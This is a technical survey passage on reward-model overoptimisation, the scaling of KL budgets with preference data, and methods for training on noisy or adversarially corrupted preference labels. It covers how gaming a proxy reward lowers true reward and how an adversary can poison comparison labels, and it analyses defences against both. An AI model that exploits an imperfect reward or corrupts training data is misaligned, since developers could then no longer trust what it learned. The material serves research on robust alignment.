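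Optimising an inaccurate reward doesn't always lower the true reward. For example, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a constant error in every reward does no harm. According to results summarised in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), the outcome depends on how common extreme errors are. If they are rarer than extreme true rewards, harder optimisation keeps raising the true reward. As they become more common, the gain shrinks, and eventually the true reward falls.

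### Gold-reward experiments

Tracking true reward throughout optimisation would take many human labels, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the annotators with a large *gold* reward model. They used it to label comparisons and trained smaller *proxy* reward models on those labels. They then optimised only against a proxy, but could score every response with the gold model.

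They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning with PPO. The other was *best-of-N sampling*, which draws N responses from an unchanged policy and returns the one with the highest proxy reward. Its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, or 5.9 for N = 1,000. With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in gold reward closely followed

- d · (a − b·d) for best-of-N sampling,
- d · (a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

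where a and b are constants fitted to each proxy and method. In the best-of-N formula, the gain first grows like the square root of the KL divergence. It peaks at d = a/(2b) and is gone at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data up to N = 1,000, then confirmed it up to N = 60,000.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar improvement, so a KL budget that suits one method may not suit the other. Adding a KL penalty to reinforcement learning did not measurably increase the gold reward reached at a given divergence. The penalty had the same effect as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

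In the experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Beyond that, more comparisons gave higher gold rewards and less overoptimisation, but a and b didn't change as regularly with the amount of data as with proxy size. A developer who collected ten times as many comparisons therefore couldn't work out from these results how much further to optimise.

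DPO's results show a similar peak, even though it has no separate reward model to overoptimise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained models of three sizes to summarise online posts, using DPO and two related methods at seven values of β. They used GPT-4's judgments in place of gold reward. Win rates rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted them well. When β allowed a large divergence, the best policy often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. For DPO, how accurately the policy's implied reward predicted preferences had little or no relation to the policy's win rate, so this accuracy can't show when to stop training.

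### A joint law for data and divergence

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derive a law for the missing relationship. They model training as a search for a good response in a very large pool.

Each response in the pool has a true reward drawn independently from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, independently of the others. The dataset contains M comparisons, and whoever chooses the pairs knows neither the rewards nor the future prompt. The reference policy has no information about rewards, so it achieves the average reward. The trained policy may use the comparisons in any way, as long as its expected KL divergence from the reference policy is at most K.

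Let Δ be the trained policy's expected gain in true reward over the reference policy. Then

Δ ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

In the other direction, there are datasets and reference policies for which the best use of the comparisons achieves nearly

σ · √(2 · min{K, log(p√(2M))}),

when both terms in the minimum are large. Since log √M is half of log M, the two bounds differ by a factor of at most about √2. In short, the gain grows like √min{log M, K}. Both bounds also hold with noisy Bradley-Terry labels, though the gain may approach the second one only with more data.

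The proof of the upper bound has two parts, one for each term in the minimum. The first compares the trained policy with the reference policy, under which the chosen response's reward R is normal with mean μ. A standard inequality states that the average of any quantity f under one distribution is at most the KL divergence from a second distribution plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Taking f = t(R − μ), for any positive number t, gives

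t · Δ ≤ K + t²σ²/2.

Dividing by t and choosing t = √(2K)/σ gives Δ ≤ σ√(2K). This bound doesn't involve the data, so even a policy chosen with full knowledge of every reward could gain no more within the budget.

The second part counts responses. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and on average at most 2pM of these are admissible for a new prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. At best, the policy picks the compared admissible response with the highest reward. The expected maximum of m independent normal rewards is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, and a calculation like the earlier one gives the term log(1 + 2pM).

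This second limit would hold even if each comparison revealed the exact rewards of both responses, because in this model the logarithm comes from how slowly the best response in a sample improves as the sample grows.

For the lower bound, Aouad and colleagues compare every pair among about √(2M) responses to learn their order. The policy then draws a random subset of at most e^K admissible responses and picks the highest-ranked one. Selecting one response from e^K equally likely ones gives a KL divergence of K, so the policy stays within its limit. With noisy labels, it ranks responses by their share of wins, and the resulting loss shrinks to zero as M grows.

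They conclude that K should grow in proportion to log(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the data's value unused, and a larger one risks overoptimisation. The theorem proves only the claim about smaller budgets. The proxy in its lower bound is each response's expected reward given the data, so the proxy's errors average out for every policy. With this proxy, a larger budget can be useless, but it can't reduce the expected true reward. The risk of a decline comes from reward models that don't match this expected reward.

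### What the experiment tested

To test the law, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxy models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public chatbot leaderboard, drew 600 responses to each from a fixed reference policy, and paired them into 300 comparisons per prompt. The datasets ranged from 600 comparisons, covering two prompts, to 300,000, covering all 1,000. In the noiseless condition, the response with the higher gold reward always won. In the noisy condition, labels followed the Bradley-Terry model, and 33.6% differed from the noiseless labels.

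For evaluation, they generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. They optimised against each proxy both by best-of-N sampling and by weighting each response in proportion to exp(r̂/β), which approximates the KL-regularised optimum without training a policy. For every proxy they recorded the highest average gain in gold reward at any N or β tested, then fitted a straight line to these peaks against √log M, log M, √M or M. The table gives the R² of some of these fits, where 1 is a perfect fit.

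| Proxy and labels | Method | √log M | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion, noiseless | best-of-N | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 billion, noisy | best-of-N | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7 billion, noisy | best-of-N | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4 billion, noiseless | weighting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Logarithmic growth clearly fits the experimental results better than √M or M, but √log M and log M fit almost equally well. Statistical tests favour √log M for the two larger proxies with noiseless labels, while log M fits slightly better for the smallest proxy with noisy labels. The two functions have almost the same shape between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. If they agree at both ends of that range, they differ in between by at most about 4% of the total rise.

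According to the law, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, should multiply the gain by √(12.6/6.4), or 1.40, if p is close to 1 and K is large enough. If the gain were proportional to log M, it would nearly double. The fits don't test either figure because each line has a free intercept, so the predicted gain needn't be proportional to √log M.

The assumption that rewards are normally distributed also matters. The largest of m independent rewards grows like √log m if they are normal, but like log m if high rewards are more common, as in an exponential distribution. If rewards have an upper limit, the maximum levels off. Aouad and colleagues examined gold rewards for four prompts. None of the distributions was normal, and all were skewed towards low values.

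The fits also describe the height of the peak, not the KL divergence at which it occurs, so they support the advice about K only indirectly. The researchers located each peak using gold rewards, which a developer doesn't have.

### Why slow growth can coexist with fast rates

When the target is fixed, suboptimality ε can shrink like 1/√M or 1/M under the earlier theorems, far faster than any logarithmic rate. But ε measures how far a policy falls short of a fixed best policy, while Δ measures how much it improves on the reference policy. If the pool held only 1,000 responses, all admissible, the best would be about 3.2σ above average. About 500,000 noiseless comparisons would rank them all, and suboptimality would then be zero. In the model, the gain keeps growing with M only because the pool always contains more responses that nobody has compared.

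The other difference is that comparisons do not generalise in the selection model. Rewards there are independent, so a comparison is informative only about the two responses in it, whereas in most of the earlier theorems comparisons of some responses help to predict the rewards of others. Real reward models fall somewhere between the two. The proxies in the experiment were evaluated on new prompts, so they did generalise, but their gains still grew slowly.

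A theorem about best-of-N sampling shows that a logarithmic budget and a fast rate can go together. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, assume a bounded reward and let e² be the mean squared error of r̂ on the reference policy's responses. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, they bound the shortfall in expected reward by

C/N + √N · e,

where C is the coverage of the policy one hopes to match. The first term falls with N because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good response. The second rises because a larger sample is also more likely to contain a response that r̂ badly overrates. With C = 2.3 and e = 0.01, the terms are equal at N = 38, where each is 0.06. At N = 1,000, the second has grown to 0.32.

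The best N is of order (C/e)^(2/3). If e² shrinks like 1/M, the best N grows like M^(1/3), and the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling grows like (1/3) log M. The bound on the shortfall shrinks like M^(−1/3), so 500 times the data makes it about eight times smaller. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that best-of-N can't do better in general, but that a version with χ²-regularisation can.

### Scaling with human labels

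A gold reward model is a poor substitute for a person in at least two ways. Gao and colleagues note that human labels can differ from what people want, a source of overoptimisation that their set-up leaves out. The proxy and gold models may also share mistakes, which would make the proxy look more reliable than it is.

The largest recent study of human data is *WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025), which trained reward models on about 15 million pairs of forum answers ranked by users' votes. On tests with deliberately flawed answers, prediction error fell as a power law in the amount of data. On questions with verifiable answers, only the larger models improved consistently with more data. On subjective preferences, more data brought no clear improvement at any model size. The researchers suspect that the forum voters' preferences conflict with those of the test annotators, for example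 about length. More votes of the same kind wouldn't remove such a conflict.

They also used the reward models for best-of-N sampling with N fixed at 256. The largest model gave its best results on one chat benchmark after 0.6 million pairs, but kept improving on another until 10 million. Even here, AI judges rather than people scored both benchmarks.

The number of comparisons also does not measure their quality, and the law for M treats them all alike. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human-verified labels to guide AI annotators through a pool of 40 million pairs, and kept 26 million. Their best reward models outperformed earlier open ones on seven benchmarks, which they attribute to careful selection as well as scale.

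*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of comparisons up to 200,000 and measured the trained policy's win rate against its starting point. A reward model trained on human feedback supplied the labels. With online collection and deliberate exploration, fewer than 20,000 comparisons matched the result of 200,000 collected in advance. The law for M doesn't cover the online case, because it assumes that pairs are chosen without using earlier labels.

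They fitted a curve in which the loss rate falls as a power of M, the number of comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, if the reward gap were the same on every prompt, it would grow like log M, which is faster than √log M. Their forecast that a million comparisons collected online will match a billion collected in advance depends on the curve holding far beyond the range of the data.

None of these studies measures how people's ratings of a trained policy change with the number of human comparisons behind it.

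### Choosing a budget in practice

The theory describes how a KL budget should change with the amount of data, but it doesn't give a starting value, because p and the quality of the reward model are unknown. Suppose best-of-N sampling works well at a KL divergence of 4 with 30,000 comparisons, and the developer then increases the dataset to 300,000. In the selection model's upper bound, the useful divergence grows by log 10, or 2.3, which corresponds to multiplying N by about 10. It grows by half as much in the matching construction (multiplying N by about 3.2) and by a third as much in the bounded-reward theorem (about 2.2).

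The developer can then try several values in this range and have people compare the resulting responses, which the original data may hardly cover.

These fresh comparisons can also improve the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing the same total distance d into k rounds, each with a new reward model, would add b·d·log k to the final gain if a and b stayed constant. In simulations with a gold reward model, *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) found that overoptimisation shrank from round to round, but the improvement began to level off after three rounds.

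## Allowing for random labelling errors and shifted preferences

Most of the theorems so far assume correctly recorded labels, but annotators sometimes accidentally record the losing response as the winner. Even correctly recorded labels can be misleading if the people who later use the model want different things from the annotators. Both problems are separate from the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model, in which the response with the lower reward sometimes wins. Malicious label flips need other methods, which the next section covers.

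### Why disagreement is not an error rate

In 2022, OpenAI reported that the annotators for InstructGPT agreed with each other about 73% of the time. The 27% disagreement could come from labelling errors or from the randomness already in the Bradley-Terry model. If annotators follow that model without errors and every pair has a reward gap of 1.65, the better response wins 84% of the time, and two annotators disagree on 2 × 0.84 × 0.16, or 27%, of pairs. Annotators who would always prefer the better response, but whose labels flip 16% of the time, disagree equally often. A developer should correct for flips only in the second case.

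More recent papers cite rates of "noise" in preference labels. *ROPO* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) cites studies that put noise at 20–40% for both human and AI annotators. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates above 25% for HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human comparisons. However, *ROPO* counts ambiguous preferences as noise along with incorrect ones, so a developer can't use these figures as flip rates.

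### What flips do to the fitted reward

In the simplest model of labelling errors, every label flips with the same probability ε_flip, whatever the prompt and responses. A response with a true win rate of p then has an observed win rate of

(1 − ε_flip) · p + ε_flip · (1 − p) = ε_flip + (1 − 2ε_flip) · p.

In the running example, A wins 73% of comparisons when there are no labelling errors. If random errors flip 20% of the labels, its observed win rate is 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.73, or 64%, and maximum likelihood gives a reward gap of 0.57 instead of 1. With β = 0.5, the DPO policy then produces A with probability 0.44 instead of 0.65. Its J is 0.046 below the optimum, and more comparisons with the same error rate won't reduce this shortfall.

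| True gap | True win rate | Fitted gap, 20% flips | Fitted gap, 40% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.57 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 1.36 | 0.40 |

Flips shrink wide gaps the most, because no observed win rate can exceed 1 − ε_flip. A smaller β therefore can't correct the shrinkage on every pair at once. But uniform flips keep Borda scores in the same order, because they change each score b into ε_flip + (1 − 2ε_flip) · b. The fitted rewards also keep their order if the reward model can assign any reward to each response.

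The practical effect of random labelling errors varies a great deal. Liang and colleagues randomly flipped 40% of the labels in several datasets and used GPT-4 as the judge. For models trained with DPO, Mistral-7B's win rate fell from 90.6% to 82.7% on a chat benchmark, and Llama-2-7B's fell from 56.8% to 35.2% on summaries of online posts.

### Correcting the loss for a known flip rate

Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, look for a loss that equals the clean DPO loss on average, even though its inputs contain flips. Let L be the DPO loss on a comparison, and L′ the loss on the same comparison with winner and loser exchanged. The new loss takes the values M and M′ in these two cases. Averaging over a possible flip should give back the clean loss whichever response truly won, so

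- (1 − ε_flip) · M + ε_flip · M′ = L,
- (1 − ε_flip) · M′ + ε_flip · M = L′.

Multiplying the first equation by 1 − ε_flip, the second by ε_flip, and subtracting removes M′. The result is the loss of *robust DPO*:

M = [(1 − ε_flip) · L − ε_flip · L′] / (1 − 2ε_flip).

When 20% of labels are flipped, the corrected loss is 1.33L − 0.33L′. In the running example, using it has the same effect as replacing the observed 64% win rate with the true rate, (0.64 − 0.2)/0.6, or about 73%.

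An older method, *conservative DPO*, adds the two losses instead, with weights 1 − ε_flip and ε_flip. This guards against overconfidence but has the same effect as flipping the labels a second time, so the win rate of A falls from 64% to 58% and the fitted gap from 0.57 to 0.34.

For policies of the form π(y|x) ∝ exp(θ·φ(x, y)) with d known features, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues prove that robust DPO's error in θ is at most of order

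√(d/n) / (1 − 2ε_flip),

times a factor for β and saturation. The shortfall in expected reward, relative to the KL-regularised optimum, has the same order if the reference policy's responses vary enough in every feature direction. This amounts to all-policy coverage. To keep the same guarantee, the number of comparisons must grow by 1/(1 − 2ε_flip)². That is 1.6 times as many at 10% flips, 2.8 times at 20%, 6.3 times at 30% and 25 times at 40%.

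The factor of 2.8 is accurate for near-ties, but flips increase the number of comparisons needed by much more when the reward gap is wide. At a reward gap of 5, estimating the gap with a standard error of 0.1 takes 15,000 clean comparisons, or about a million with 20% flips. The information about a wide gap comes from how rarely the worse response wins, and those rare wins are hard to distinguish from the far more numerous flips. The theorem's bound is loose enough to cover this increase because its saturation factor is very pessimistic.

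Subtracting L′ also removes the loss's lower bound. When the DPO margin m on a single comparison is large, L is close to zero and L′ is close to m, so the corrected loss is about −0.33m. A network flexible enough to memorise individual comparisons can therefore keep lowering the loss by widening its margins. The theorem rules this out by assuming that the policy's parameters stay within a fixed bound.

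In their main test, Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the true reward. They used 10,000 comparisons and flipped 40% of the labels. After 1,000 steps, the average reward was 0.99 for robust DPO, 0.88 for ordinary DPO and 0.83 for conservative DPO. Ordinary DPO on clean labels also reached 0.99. But the clean labels always favoured the response with the higher reward, so the test left out the randomness that the Bradley-Terry model assumes.

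### When the flip rate is unknown

The theorem assumes that the developer sets the flip rate to its true value. The next table shows what happens in the running example if the true rate is 20% but the developer sets a different one, with β = 0.5 and unlimited comparisons.

| Flip rate set | Corrected win rate of A | Fitted gap | Probability of A | Shortfall on J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 64% | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.046 |
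| 10% | 67% | 0.72 | 0.51 | 0.019 |
| 20% | 73% | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0 |
| 30% | 85% | 1.71 | 0.88 | 0.072 |
| 40% | above 100% | no finite value | 1 | 0.22 |

Correcting for too few flips still helps here, but correcting for 30% flips is worse than not correcting, and correcting for 40% produces a policy that always gives A.

Comparisons of one pair aren't enough to estimate the flip rate, because a 64% win rate fits every finite row of the table equally well. Comparisons among three responses are enough if the Bradley-Terry model is exactly right. Suppose A has a reward 1 higher than B, and B has a reward 1 higher than C. Without flips, the fitted gap between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps. With 20% flips, the fitted gap is 0.57 between A and B, 0.57 between B and C, and 0.99 between A and C, but the first two add up to 1.14. We can therefore estimate the flip rate by finding the only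 value that makes the corrected gaps add up.

The discrepancy is small, though, and reaches two standard errors only after about 2,400 comparisons of each pair. Any other departure from Bradley-Terry, such as lasting differences between annotators, can also stop the gaps from adding up, and a developer would then mistake that departure for flips.

Ray Chowdhury and colleagues suggest choosing the flip rate by cross-validation, which means testing several values on held-out data. Held-out accuracy is a poor guide because it depends only on which response the model favours, and the model favours A in every finite row of the table. Another option is to include comparisons with an obvious answer, such as a correct answer against gibberish, and count how often annotators choose the wrong response. This gives a fairly direct estimate of the flip rate for obvious pairs, but annotators may make more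 mistakes on difficult ones.

### Putting flips into the likelihood

A different correction keeps maximum likelihood and adds flips to the model of how labels arise. If the policy predicts that the recorded winner wins with probability p, the loss is

−log[(1 − ε_flip) · p + ε_flip · (1 − p)].

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive a loss that equals this one up to a constant, and call its DPO version UDPO. With unlimited comparisons of a pair, this loss has the same optimum as robust DPO, so the table of wrongly set rates applies to both. Unlike robust DPO's loss, it is bounded above and below. With 20% flips it never exceeds 1.61, and its gradient vanishes when the policy strongly contradicts a label. Training can therefore treat an implausible label as a flip, whereas robust DPO gives every comparison more weight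 than ordinary DPO does.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also prove that setting the flip rate too high does no harm if the better response wins every clean comparison. The correct fitted gap is then infinite, so no correction can overshoot it. The rate would be much easier to choose if this result held generally, but with Bradley-Terry labels the correct gap is finite and a correction can overshoot it. If A wins 73% of clean comparisons and the developer sets a flip rate of 20%, the fitted gap is 2.04, twice the true one.

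Their experiments used GPT-5 to compare each trained model with the model before preference training. For Llama-3.2-3B on a dialogue dataset with 40% added flips, UDPO won 85.6% of comparisons, robust DPO 84.4% and ordinary DPO 69.8%. Without added flips, the figures were 90.8%, 88.0% and 85.4%. Wang, Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement without added flips to errors already in the dataset. Wider fitted gaps could also explain it, because they move the policy further from the reference policy and the win rate doesn't penalize that.

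### Flips that depend on the example

Labellers probably make more mistakes on long or confusing responses, so a correction with one flip rate would overcorrect easy pairs and undercorrect difficult ones. *When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses the same likelihood but gives each comparison its own flip probability. A logistic regression predicts this probability from the two responses' lengths, their probabilities under the policy, and the policy's implied rewards. Training alternates between updating the regression and updating the policy. If the predicted flip probability exceeds one half, the gradient reverses and the policy is trained as if the recorded loser had won.

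The method, FA-DPO, was tested on labels with simulated flips that depended on the same kinds of features. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B with 40% of labels flipped. Accuracy is the share of clean test comparisons in which the policy's implied reward is higher for the true winner.

| Method | Accuracy | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|
| FA-DPO | 78.9% | 68.5% |
| DPO | 65.0% | 56.1% |
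| Robust DPO | 64.0% | 55.9% |

This test favours FA-DPO because a logistic model generated the flips, and FA-DPO fits the same kind of model to predict them. Xu, Ye and colleagues made the test harder by giving the fitted regression only the length features, but those features still predicted the actual flips. A developer with human labels doesn't know in advance which features predict flips.

One theorem shows that the policy's optimum is correct if the flip probabilities are correct. Another shows that the regression converges to the right flip probabilities if the policy already predicts clean preferences correctly. Neither shows that alternating between training the policy and estimating the flip probabilities gets both right. For example, if short answers win more often than the model predicts, annotators may prefer short answers, or they may make mistakes on long ones. The method needs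 other evidence to tell these apart.

### Guarantees that cover only the ranking

Another way to avoid estimating the flip rate is to use a loss whose optimum doesn't depend on it. Liang and colleagues add such a term to the DPO loss. For a comparison with margin m, the term is σ(−m), the probability, under the policy's implied reward, that the recorded loser is preferred. It lies between 0 and 1, so one bad label has only a limited effect.

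If A has an observed win rate of p, the average of this term is

p + (1 − 2p) · σ(m),

which is a straight line in σ(m). When p is above one half the line slopes down, so the minimum is at σ(m) = 1. Flips at any rate below 50% bring p closer to one half but never past it, and the optimum stays the same.

This guarantee preserves which response wins more often, but not how much more often. The optimal margin is infinite whether A wins 51% or 99% of comparisons. In the running example, the policy would always give A and score no better on J than the untrained reference policy.

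ROPO keeps the ordinary DPO loss at a small weight, which makes the margin finite. In its main setting, ROPO gives the bounded term 14 times the weight of the DPO loss. The fitted gap in the running example is then about 3.3 with clean labels and 2.5 with 20% of labels flipped, so flips still affect the result. Both values are far above the true gap of 1.

The method also discards the comparisons with the highest loss, typically 20% of the dataset. This removes many flips but can also remove genuine upsets. If A wins 73 of 100 clean comparisons and training discards 20 of the 27 upsets, A wins 91% of those that remain. To replace the discarded data, ROPO generates new responses and labels them as worse than the original ones.

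On summaries, Mistral-7B trained with ROPO had a win rate of 79.0% without added flips and 75.8% with 40% added flips, while DPO fell from 63.0% to 49.6%. On a chat dataset with 40% flips, the new loss alone raised the win rate from 82.7% to 86.3%, and discarding comparisons as well raised it to 88.1%. These are good results for a developer who wants the better response as often as possible, but they give little evidence about whether the policy is close to the KL-regularised optimum.

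Im and Li also study ranking, but for ordinary losses such as DPO's and after a limited number of training steps. They measure how often the trained model picks the wrong winner on new comparisons. Their theorem assumes that prompts form two clusters on a high-dimensional sphere, with opposite answers preferred in each. If the clusters are far enough apart and the dataset is large enough, the error rate stays below a constant times

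exp(−dγ² / (5(2 + γ))),

where d is the number of dimensions and γ measures how tight the clusters are. This holds for flip rates up to one half minus a margin of order ((2 + γ)/γ) · √(log n/n). With d = 512, the exponential is about 10^(−15) at γ = 1 but 0.47 at γ = 1/8, where it guarantees almost nothing.

Im and Li checked this with Llama-3.1-8B on statements that express particular attitudes. The average internal representations of agreeing and disagreeing statements were 18.3 apart for one attitude and 5.1 apart for another, and accuracy on the first stayed high up to a larger flip rate. They found a similar pattern when labels became more random in the Bradley-Terry sense instead of being flipped. A developer can measure this distance before training, but needs clean labels to sort the statements into the two groups.

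### When users want something different

None of these corrections helps if the labels correctly record the preferences of people other than those the policy is meant to serve. *Distributionally robust optimisation* allows for this by minimising the largest expected loss over a set of possible data distributions. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the DPO loss, using every distribution of prompts, responses and labels within a distance ρ of the original one.

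The two versions of the method measure distance differently.

- KLDPO uses KL divergence. The worst case for a fixed dataset can only reweight existing comparisons, and a comparison's weight is proportional to exp(loss/τ), where a smaller τ corresponds to a larger ρ.
- WDPO uses Wasserstein distance, the cost of moving probability from some data points to others. The worst case can include comparisons that nobody collected. In practice, training adds a penalty for how sharply the loss changes when the data change slightly.

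In the running example with τ = 1 and a margin of 1, KLDPO gives each comparison that B wins e times the weight of each one that A wins. The reweighted data are then split evenly between A and B, so training reduces the margin until it settles at 0.5, half the true gap. The smaller margin would help if future users liked B more than the annotators did.

KLDPO would make flipped labels more harmful, because they usually have a high loss and KLDPO gives high-loss labels more weight. ROPO would discard them. With 20% flips, the margin in the example falls from 0.57 to 0.28. A developer has to decide whether high-loss labels are mistakes or early evidence of what other users want, and the loss alone doesn't distinguish the two.

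Xu, Vemuri and colleagues prove that the error in θ shrinks like n^(−1/4) for both versions, compared with n^(−1/2) for ordinary DPO. Halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons, rather than 4 times as many. Whether a better analysis could recover the faster rate is an open question. The error is the distance from the best worst-case policy, not from the policy the new users would want. The guarantee helps those users only if their preferences lie within distance ρ, and no one can tell from the annotators' data whether they do.

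In one test, GPT-2 was trained on preferences that mostly favoured text expressing fear, then evaluated on preferences that shifted towards anger. DPO got much worse as the shift grew, while WDPO and KLDPO stayed stable. In another test, KLDPO raised Llama-3.1-8B's score for following instructions from 0.62 to as much as 0.75, but its score on a multistep reasoning benchmark fell from 0.44 to at most 0.36. These benchmarks test abilities, so they provide only indirect evidence about shifted preferences.

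*Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) argues that these methods are too conservative. Their worst case can change the whole distribution, so it may put weight on prompts and responses that rarely occur, and guarding against these can slow improvement on ordinary ones. The paper's alternative, DPO-PRO, changes only the win rate q of each pair, by at most √(ρ · q(1 − q)). With ρ = 0.04, a win rate of 73% can fall to 64%, and a pair with a win rate of 55% becomes a tie.

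The correction needs an estimate of q, from several annotators or from an AI judge that gives probabilities. Many human datasets have only one label per pair. In that case the estimate is 0 or 1, the allowed change is zero, and DPO-PRO is the same as ordinary DPO.

### Doubly robust alignment

Even if every label is correct, a developer may have the wrong model of how the data arose. *Doubly Robust Alignment for Large Language Models* (2025) adapts a technique from causal inference that uses two models and works if either is correct. The first is a preference model, such as Bradley-Terry, which predicts which response wins a comparison. The second is a model of the reference policy, which generated the responses in the dataset.

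To estimate how often a new policy beats the reference policy, the method starts with the preference model's predictions for the new policy's responses. It then adds a correction from the dataset, the average of

(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) · (actual result − predicted result).

If the preference model is correct, its errors average zero for every response, so wrong weights add no bias. If the reference policy is correct, the weights make the dataset representative of the new policy, so the correction cancels the preference model's average error.

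In the running example, the policy that gives A with probability 0.65 beats a response from the reference policy 60% of the time. A preference model that gives both responses equal odds in every comparison predicts 50%, and the correction adds the missing 10 points. If the developer also wrongly believes that the reference policy gives A half the time, the correction adds only about 2 points.

Because of these weights, the method still needs good coverage. It also relies on correct labels. If 20% of the labels were flipped, the estimate in the example would be 56% instead of 60%, even if both models were exactly right about clean preferences.

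## Allowing for labels corrupted by an adversary

An adversary can try to change what a model learns by submitting false comparisons or altering those made by honest annotators. Corrections for a known flip rate assume that errors are random, so they can fail when an adversary chooses which labels to change. Theorists instead assume that the adversary can corrupt at most a fraction α of the comparisons, and look for bounds that hold however the adversary corrupts them.

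### Models of corruption

Random flips, which the previous section covers, are the weakest model, because the adversary chooses nothing.

Under *Huber contamination*, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, each label independently has probability α of coming from a distribution that the adversary picks. The adversary can pick a different distribution for each pair. If α is 10% and A's true win rate is 73%, the adversary can move the observed rate to anywhere between 66% and 76%. *Square χPO* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) uses this model.

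Under *strong corruption*, the adversary sees the whole dataset and then changes up to a fraction α of the labels, so it can concentrate on a few pairs. If it can change 1% of the labels in a large dataset, it could change the label on every comparison about one medicine, whereas Huber contamination would affect only about 1% of those comparisons. *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (Zhou, Wu and Orabona, 2025) gives a defence against strong corruption of labels.

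In *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024) call their model Huber contamination, but it allows a stronger adversary than either of the models above. The adversary inspects the data first and can alter the responses as well as the labels.

### Why more data does not remove the error

Suppose A wins exactly half of a very large number of recorded comparisons with B, and an adversary may have altered 10% of the labels. A's true win rate could then be anywhere from 40% to 60%, and the true reward gap anywhere from −0.41 to 0.41. Collecting more comparisons with the same share of altered labels doesn't narrow these ranges.

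A policy that always gives A loses 0.41 in expected reward if B is better. Giving each response half the time limits the loss to 0.20 whichever is better, and no method can guarantee less. For small α, this unavoidable loss is about 2α. The best error one can hope for is therefore the sum of a term proportional to α and a term that shrinks as n grows.

The argument depends on α staying fixed. If an adversary can alter only 1,000 labels in total, their share falls as the dataset grows, and the error can go to zero.

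### Fitting a reward to corrupted labels

Mandal and colleagues use *trimmed maximum likelihood*, which looks for a reward function and a fraction 1 − α of the comparisons such that those comparisons are as likely as possible under that reward. Their algorithm alternates between fitting a reward and discarding the comparisons that are least likely under it. It then builds a confidence set around the fitted reward and uses that set to choose a policy pessimistically.

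The next table shows how trimming affects the estimated reward gap in the running example, where the true gap is 1, A wins 73 of 100 clean comparisons, and α is 10%.

| What the adversary did | Recorded wins for A | Gap without trimming | Gap with trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 73 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Took 10 wins from A | 63 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Gave A 10 more wins | 83 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Trimming helps if the adversary altered labels to favor the worse response. Otherwise it makes the estimate worse, because it removes genuine labels that happen to favor the worse response. With only a single pair of responses, we can't tell from the data which case applies. Trimming is more useful when comparisons of many different responses share the same features, because altered labels can then contradict a pattern in the rest of the data.

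Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, keep every comparison but give each one its own correction δ. The winner's predicted probability becomes σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l) + δ), and training adds a penalty of λ|δ| so that most corrections stay at zero. For a given reward function, the best correction is

δ = max{log(1/λ − 1) − (r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), 0}.

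This caps the influence of any one comparison on the fitted reward at λ. Under ordinary maximum likelihood, a label that strongly contradicts the fitted reward has an influence close to 1. The cap also reduces the influence of correct labels that favor the lower-reward response, so with λ = 0.1 and unlimited clean comparisons, the fitted gap in the running example would be 3.3.

For a setting with a separate reward for every response, Bukharin and colleagues prove that the mean squared error of the fitted reward gaps on the dataset is of order

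(s + m)/n,

where s is the number of corrupted comparisons and m is the number of prompt–response pairs. The error vanishes if s grows more slowly than n. If s is a fixed share α of the data, the squared error stays at order α, so the error itself stays at order √α.

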